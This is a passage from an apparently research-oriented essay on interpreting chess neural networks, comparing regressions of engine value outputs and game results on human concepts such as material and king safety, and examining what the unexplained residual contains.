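The queen values are close, but this depends on the filters. Without his capture filter, Pav's estimate of the queen's value is 8.0 pawns, 1.5 pawns less than the estimate from AlphaZero's unfiltered games.

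The rook values differ more, but chance could account for much of that. Tomašev and colleagues give no error bars. If their rook and pawn weights were as noisy as Pav's would be with 10,000 positions, and the errors were independent, the 95% margin on the rook would be roughly ±0.9 pawns. They also applied the method to chess variants, including one where stalemate counts as a win. That rule mainly affects certain endgames, yet the rook came out at 4.76 instead of 5.63.

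Only Pav had to allow for differences in skill. Stronger players tend to win material and also win more games for other reasons, so a regression without ratings would overestimate the value of the pieces. Ratings measure skill imperfectly, and Pav estimated that the error in the difference between two players' ratings has a standard deviation of about 58 points. To correct for this error, he added increasing amounts of noise to the ratings, refitted the regression each time, and extrapolated the trend in each weight back to what it would be if the ratings had no error.

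The correction raised the weight on rating difference from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that ratings predict results exactly as designed. It hardly changed the piece weights, with the queen's value rising from 9.4 to 9.6 pawns. The players' skill still affects which positions occur, but a regression on AlphaZero's value output doesn't need this correction because the network's input doesn't include their ratings.

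How well the players use an advantage matters too. In *Comments on piece values*, the same blogger replaced Stockfish's evaluation with random numbers but kept its normal search. A fit to the resulting games gave values of 1.83 pawns for a knight, 2.18 for a bishop, 3.56 for a rook and 5.09 for a queen. Both sets of values came from engine games and the same kind of fit, yet the queen's value fell by almost half. Weaker play changes both the positions that arise and how often an extra piece leads to a win, and the blogger's test can't separate these two effects.

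To avoid the question of how an imbalance arises, Pav removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish 17.1 play itself. This gives one side an advantage without the compensation that usually comes with it in real games. Over 461,000 games, a knight was worth 2.7 pawns, a bishop 2.9, a rook 3.6 and a queen only 4.9, close to the queen value Tang and colleagues obtained by removing pieces from grandmaster positions.

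Every piece was worth more rating points in self-play than in human games at half-moves 10 to 19. A pawn was worth 93 points instead of 23, and a knight 250 instead of 97. The queen's value was proportionally less different, at 460 instead of 379. Pav suggests that the cause could be unfinished exchanges, some other selection effect in the human positions, or Stockfish's better use of an advantage, but leaves the question open.

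Memorised openings can't be the whole explanation, because a difference also appeared when Pav repeated both analyses for Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. The queen was worth about 11.9 pawns in the early human positions and 5.6 in the engine games.

The table can't show the effect of the positions alone, because the fits differ in many other ways. A researcher would need to use the same target, loss and filter for both sources to isolate that effect. This is easy with a network's value output as the target, because the network can evaluate any position from either source.

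### Game results and network values as targets

A regression on results and a regression on a network's value output can disagree even if they use the same positions. Park's study gives the clearest evidence. Park collected opening positions from Lichess games in October 2025 and kept 1,661 that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search. For each position, Park predicted White's average score from the players' ratings and the time control, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score to get the skew. The median size of the skew was about 1.8 percentage points, which is about the effect of 20 centipawns near equality on the Lichess curve.

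To test whether the skews were more than noise, Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups and kept only games between players in the same group. Each position then had two skews, measured on different players. Within each family of openings, a skew one point larger in the first group went with a skew 0.69 points larger in the second, on average. This slope would be about 0 if the skews were only noise. Noise in the first group's skews lowers the slope, and correcting for it gives about 1.05. When Park compared the October skews with those from June 2026, the slope was 0.90.

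The skews are unlikely to come from small errors in Stockfish's evaluation. Leela also evaluated 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as about level, and differences in Stockfish's scores explained only 2.1% of the variance in skew within opening families. However, players choose their openings, so a position might favour White either because Black's task is harder for humans or because the people who play White there know it unusually well. Park is testing this in a separate study that assigns positions to players at random.

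An effect equivalent to 20 centipawns is a minor problem for most piece values, but it matters more for subtle concepts. Suppose humans often defend badly when their king is slightly exposed, although a strong engine can hold the position easily. King safety would then get a positive weight in a regression on human results, even if the network gave it no weight.

The explained share also depends on the target. If draws count as 0 and the players win about equally often, the variance of the result is the share of games that aren't drawn. Suppose a network's value output has a variance of 0.16 and gives the correct average result for every position.

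| Draw rate | Variance of the result | Explained by the value output itself | Explained by concepts that capture half the value output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 17% | 8% |
| 58% | 0.42 | 38% | 19% |

The same concepts explain 50% of the variance in the network's output but only 8% of the variance in game results when few games are drawn. Most of the unexplained variance in results comes from what happens after the position, which neither the network nor the concepts can predict.

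A network's value output may also differ from the average result because of how it was trained. To encourage faster wins, Braun makes the training target less extreme for positions far from the end of the game, and also blends in a small contribution from the search. A network trained this way could give an early winning position a value lower than the average result.

### Two collections of human games

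Human games also vary. Tang and colleagues trained their piece-value networks separately on two collections: 6,925 games by Magnus Carlsen, ranging from one-minute online games to classical tournament games, and 7,656 classical games from 2023 between players rated above 2500.

| Average error on validation games | Carlsen, mixed time controls | Grandmasters, classical |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the piece's type, colour and square | 83.19 centipawns | 77.99 centipawns |
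| Given the whole board as well | 72.67 | 65.45 |
| Reduction | 12.7% | 16.1% |

The researchers suggest that classical games follow more consistent patterns, while fast online games lead to stranger positions. The simple networks' errors differ by 5.2 centipawns, 72% of the final gap of 7.2, which supports part of this explanation. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects piece values that vary more in the Carlsen collection, and the rest reflects a difference in how much the full board helps.

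Speed may not be the only cause, because Carlsen's style, his opponents and the years covered also differ. The researchers also didn't test either network on the other collection, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a network would lose on unfamiliar positions. The figures show that "human games" is too imprecise to describe a position sample.

### What a direct comparison would probably find

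No published study appears to have regressed one network's value output on the same concepts over both self-play positions and positions from human games. Some likely results follow from the differences above, but others depend on facts nobody has measured.

Human concepts would probably explain a larger share of the variance in the network's evaluation on human-game positions if material balance varies more there than in self-play. Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.15 to the value output in both samples, and everything else contributes a standard deviation of 0.20. If material balance has a standard deviation of 1.6 pawns in human games and 0.8 in self-play, it explains 59% of the variance in human games and 26% in self-play. The two shares would be equal if everything else contributed a standard deviation of 0.40 in human games, twice the self-play figure.

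Residuals could plausibly be larger for human-game positions, because hand-written terms miss most tactics and the network may evaluate unfamiliar positions less accurately. But long self-play games could produce many endgames in which a player is a pawn up but can't win. A regression would predict an advantage in these endgames, while the network correctly gives a value near 0.

The material weight is harder to predict because an extra pawn often comes with a disadvantage elsewhere. If the regression includes only material, the fitted weight is

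w = b + g × d,

where b is how much the network's value rises for an extra pawn, g is how much it rises for a pawn's worth of positional advantage, and d is the average change in positional advantage that comes with an extra pawn. Strong engines rarely give up material for nothing, so d is probably more negative in self-play. If b and g are both 0.15, and d is −0.5 in self-play and −0.2 in human games, the fitted weights are 0.075 and 0.12, although the network is the same. Adding terms for king safety, mobility and threats should reduce the difference by accounting for some of the compensation.

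Unfinished exchanges, which are probably more common in human games, would have the opposite effect unless a capture filter removed most of them.

| Result | Likely change on human positions | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight of material | Higher | Whether material really varies more in human games |
| Unstandardised weight of material | Higher after a capture filter, unclear without one | How often players have compensation for lost material |
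| Weight of threats | Higher once standardised | No counts of pieces left undefended |
| Weight of passed pawns | Lower once standardised, because there are fewer endgames | How many self-play games end by resignation |
| Typical residual | Unclear | How accurate the network is on unfamiliar positions |
| Explained share | Higher if the residuals are similar | Size of the residuals |

To test these predictions, a researcher could choose one of Leela's networks, take 100,000 positions from each source with the same capture filter, and fit the same terms with the same link function. Testing each regression on both samples would show how much the different weights affect the regressions' predictions. With the weights of 0.075 and 0.12, and the same spread and residuals as before, the regression fitted to human positions explains 48% of the variance on human positions, and the one fitted to self-play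 positions explains 41%. A large change in a weight may therefore reduce accuracy relatively little.

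## What the unexplained remainder contains

When the target is a game result, much of the residual is chance. A network's value output has no random component, because the same input always produces the same number, so every residual has a cause in the input or in the network's computation. *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989) made the same point about simulations of chemical reactions and circuits. These programs often have no measurement error, so the gap between their output and a linear formula is systematic, although researchers had sometimes treated it as random noise.

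The residual has two parts. Let m(c) be the average value output of all positions with the same concept scores c. Then

average of (v − v̂)² = average of (m(c) − v̂)² + average of (v − m(c))².

The first term on the right is the error from combining the scores badly, which a better curve or extra products of terms would reduce. The second is the variation among positions with identical scores, which no formula using only those scores can explain.

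To estimate the split, a researcher can fit a flexible model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, to the same scores and test it on new games. Suppose the value output has a variance of 0.16, and the squared residuals average 0.08 for the linear fit and 0.06 for the flexible one. Then at least 0.02 of the linear fit's error, an eighth of the total variance, came from how it combined the scores. This estimate needs care with thirteen terms, because few positions share all their scores. A very flexible model may learn that an unusual combination of scores tends to go with a fork, even if the network never combines those concepts.

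| Cause of the residual | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong curve or scale | A straight line for an output that flattens near ±1 | Plot residuals against predictions, then refit after inverting the curve |
| Interactions among listed concepts | An exposed king matters more while queens are on the board | Add products of terms, and compare residuals by phase and material |
| Poor formula for a real concept | A king-safety score that overrates attacks by a rook or queen | Try other formulas for the same concept |
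| Concept missing from the list | Passed pawns in the AlphaZero fit | Inspect the largest residuals, add a term and test it on new games |
| Inputs the concepts ignore | Castling rights or earlier positions | Keep the board fixed and change these inputs |
| The network's own errors | Different values for equivalent positions | Compare equivalent positions, or run a long search |

These causes overlap, so the amount each check appears to remove depends on the order of the checks, as with sequential shares.

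### Curves and interactions

Fitting a straight line to an output that flattens at large advantages leaves a pattern in the residuals. The predictions are too extreme for the largest advantages and too close to zero for moderate ones. Averaging the residuals within narrow ranges of the prediction reveals this pattern, and refitting after inverting the curve should remove it, apart from rounding problems near ±1.

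Interactions are easier to miss. Suppose one unit of king safety changes the value output by 0.12 with queens on the board and by 0.02 without them, and each case makes up half the sample. A linear fit gives king safety a weight of 0.07. If king safety has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both halves, it contributes 0.0074 to the variance of the output, but the linear fit captures only 0.07² = 0.0049. The other third is left in the residual. The average residual is zero both with and without queens, so comparing averages by material would not reveal the interaction. It appears in the slope of the residual on king safety, which is +0.05 with queens and −0.05 without. Adding the product of king safety and the presence of queens to the fit removes this error.

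Thirteen terms form only 78 pairs, so 100,000 positions are plenty for a regression that includes the product of every pair. Neither the AlphaZero study nor the Stockfish study describes such a regression.

### Where Stockfish's two evaluations disagreed

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson searched their sample for positions where the hand-written evaluation gave one side a clear advantage and the network gave it to the other. They examined these positions by eye. The network was generally better at evaluating threats that might take several moves to carry out, such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawn promotions.

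The hand-written formula also often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. This supports the researchers' view that king safety fitted poorly because of the formula, not because the network ignores attacks. A researcher could test this by replacing the single king-safety score with its components, such as weak squares, pawn shelter and the number of attackers, and letting the regression weight them separately. If the explained share rose substantially, that would mean the formula had used relevant information but combined it badly.

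The inspection doesn't show how much of the residual comes from threats. Pálsson and Björnsson give no counts of forks or attacks and don't compare these positions with ones where the two evaluations agreed. They also chose the positions where the evaluations disagreed most, so typical residuals could come from smaller differences, such as how the two evaluations treat pawn structure.

Any club player knows forks, mating attacks and promotions, but a hand-written evaluation handles them poorly because its programmers could leave most of them to the search. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) warned that a weighted sum of material, mobility and pawn structure works only in fairly quiet positions. His example was a queen exchange, in which White is a queen ahead for one move until Black recaptures. Stockfish's network, by contrast, learned from search scores, so its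 training rewarded it for predicting what a search would find.

A researcher could also run a short search through the available captures and compute the concept scores on the quiet position at the end. Any part of the residual that disappeared would have come from pending captures.

### Twelve capturable queens

The clearest pattern in the AlphaZero study also involves captures. McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations halfway through the trained network. They treated errors above the 99.95th percentile as extreme, which is about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In all 12 of the extreme errors in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen.

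Chance can't plausibly explain this. Even if White could capture a queen in a quarter of all positions, the probability of finding such a capture in 12 out of 12 independent positions would be about one in 17 million. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, and they didn't adjust the cut-off, so they hadn't searched for a striking example.

They attribute the outliers to a difference in how the two engines divide the work between evaluation and search. Stockfish searches further during an exchange, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to. The outliers therefore don't show that AlphaZero and Stockfish value a queen differently.

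These are errors in predicting Stockfish's score, not AlphaZero's value output. A regression of the value output on the six Stockfish terms would probably also have large residuals in these positions, because the terms mostly describe the board before the capture. But the researchers don't report inspecting the residuals of that regression. They caution that the queen captures are probably an exceptional case, and that many large errors may be failures of the probe.

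The probes used 116 concepts written for the study, including forks, pins and the chance to capture a queen. Adding these to the six terms in the value regression would show how much of the residual comes from familiar tactics.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead when choosing a move, and that it considers several lines of play. Cruz studied the output that chooses moves, but both outputs draw on shared layers, so the value output may use this information too. Concept scores for the current board can't fully represent such a calculation. However, the calculation may involve only familiar concepts, since human players also calculate ahead and then judge the resulting position by its material and king safety. A researcher could test this by adding to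 the regression the concept scores for the position at the end of an engine's best line.

### Move history and other hidden inputs

Two positions with the same pieces on the same squares can still have different expected results. Shannon included castling rights, the last move and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in his definition of a position. AlphaZero's network receives all of this, as well as repetitions and earlier positions. A player who is a rook ahead but one move from a draw under the fifty-move rule has the same material score as at the start of the count, but a very different expected result.

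*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested Leela with blank histories, copies of the current board and invented earlier positions in place of the real move history. The output hardly changed in most cases, but in some it changed a lot for unclear reasons. A version retrained to ignore history was just as strong. Move history therefore probably accounts for little of the average residual, but it could be the main cause of the residual in a few positions.

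A researcher could measure how much move history affects the value output by finding boards that players reached by different move orders and giving the network each real history. If the output for the same board varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, its variance would be 0.0004. If the squared residuals averaged 0.08, history would account for 0.5% of the residual variance.

### The network's own errors

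Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct evaluation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to +1, of positions that should have the same value.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
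| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the network gives two equivalent positions the values v₁ and v₂, the average squared error of those values is at least (v₁ − v₂)²/4, whatever the correct value is. If the values differ by 0.5, the average squared error is at least 0.0625.

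The good result for swapped colours may be misleading. AlphaZero's network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, and if Leela's does too, swapping the colours hardly changes its input. The raw value output would probably fail the other checks more often than Leela did, because Leela evaluated 400 positions in a search before giving each score, and more search made it more consistent. None of these checks can detect an error that the network makes equally in both positions.

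Some errors leave no residual. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes Leela's difficulties with zugzwang, where a player would be better off not having to move, and with related endgame manoeuvres. In one example, the move the network ranks first loses, but its value output correctly gives the winning move a 90.3% chance of success, so the error is in the move ranking and not in the evaluation being explained. An error in the value output also leaves no residual if the concepts lead to the same error. For instance, the network and the hand-written terms might both fail to account for a zugzwang and give the same wrong evaluation.

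A long search with a different engine helps separate the network's errors from useful information in the residual. If the search gives a value close to the network's, the residual probably reflects something real about the position. If the value is closer to the regression's prediction, the network probably made a mistake. The test should use a random sample of positions as well as those with the largest residuals, because large network errors are more likely to be among the latter.

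### From a large residual to knowledge humans lack

The best argument that a large residual contains non-human knowledge is the networks' playing strength. Stockfish gained 80 rating points as soon as it adopted a neural network, according to Pálsson and Björnsson, although programmers had spent years tuning the hand-written terms. AlphaZero surpassed human players without learning from human games. If the networks' departures from the human formulas were mostly errors, the networks should play worse than the formulas. At least some of the remainder must therefore be useful information that experts had not managed to put into an evaluation function.

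People know far more about chess than they have put into evaluation functions. McGrath and colleagues note that no grandmaster's assessment of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's. Stockfish's thirteen evaluation terms had to be quick to compute, and they leave out much of what strong players see. Before attributing a residual to non-human knowledge, researchers would have to rule out a badly fitting curve, interactions between terms, pending captures, poor formulas, familiar concepts missing from the list, move history and network errors. Neither chess study did this, so even if the thirteen terms explain less than half of the Stockfish network's evaluation, the rest need not contain anything new to humans.

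Comparing the network with human judgment would be more informative. Researchers could ask grandmasters to evaluate the same positions, then regress the grandmasters' evaluations and the network's on the thirteen terms. If the two residuals correlated at 0.7, the grandmasters' judgments would account for 49% of the variance that the terms left unexplained in the network's evaluations. The remaining 51% would include network errors and calculations that the grandmasters had no time to make.

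Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines its search chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples, and if activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than activations from human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

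Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles before the training and as many after it, and gained between one and five correct answers. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The results are still encouraging evidence that even top players can learn ideas from AlphaZero.

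Those ideas needn't appear in a regression's residual. Schut and colleagues count new uses of existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and many of their examples are of this kind. AlphaZero often gave less weight to material and more to space and piece activity than the grandmasters did. If it did so in every position, a regression would give material a lower weight and space a higher one, and the difference would count as explained. If the weighting depended on the position, products of terms might capture it. A network could therefore use familiar concepts in a superhuman way and leave almost no residual.

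### What a small residual leaves open

A regression can't distinguish networks that give the same outputs on the chosen positions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Suppose one network adds up the values of the pieces on the board, while another first works through all pending captures and then adds up the values of the pieces that remain. In positions with no captures, their outputs are identical, and a regression on material gives R² = 1 for both. Filtering out unfinished exchanges helps when estimating piece values, but here it would hide the difference between the two networks.

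Changing something inside the network can reveal such a calculation. Sandmann and colleagues also tried this on the puzzles that Leela's middle layers solved but its final choice got wrong. At one point in the network, 4,096 connections carry information between pairs of squares. The researchers cut the one that links the destination of the player's next move to the destination of the move after that. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this changed the odds of the correct move more than cutting the other 4,095 together. This result shows that information about a future move affects Leela's choice, which even a well-fitted regression on static concepts could not have established.

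A similar experiment could test whether the value output depends on mobility. Researchers would find the direction in the activations that best predicts the mobility score, shift the activations a small distance along it, and compare the change in the value output with mobility's fitted weight in the regression. Schut and colleagues did something similar for AlphaZero's choice of moves and found that strengthening the direction for a strategic theme could improve its results on puzzles about that theme, especially when the direction reliably identified the theme in new positions. If shifting the activations along the mobility direction left the value output unchanged, mobility's weight in the regression would probably come from its correlation with something else.
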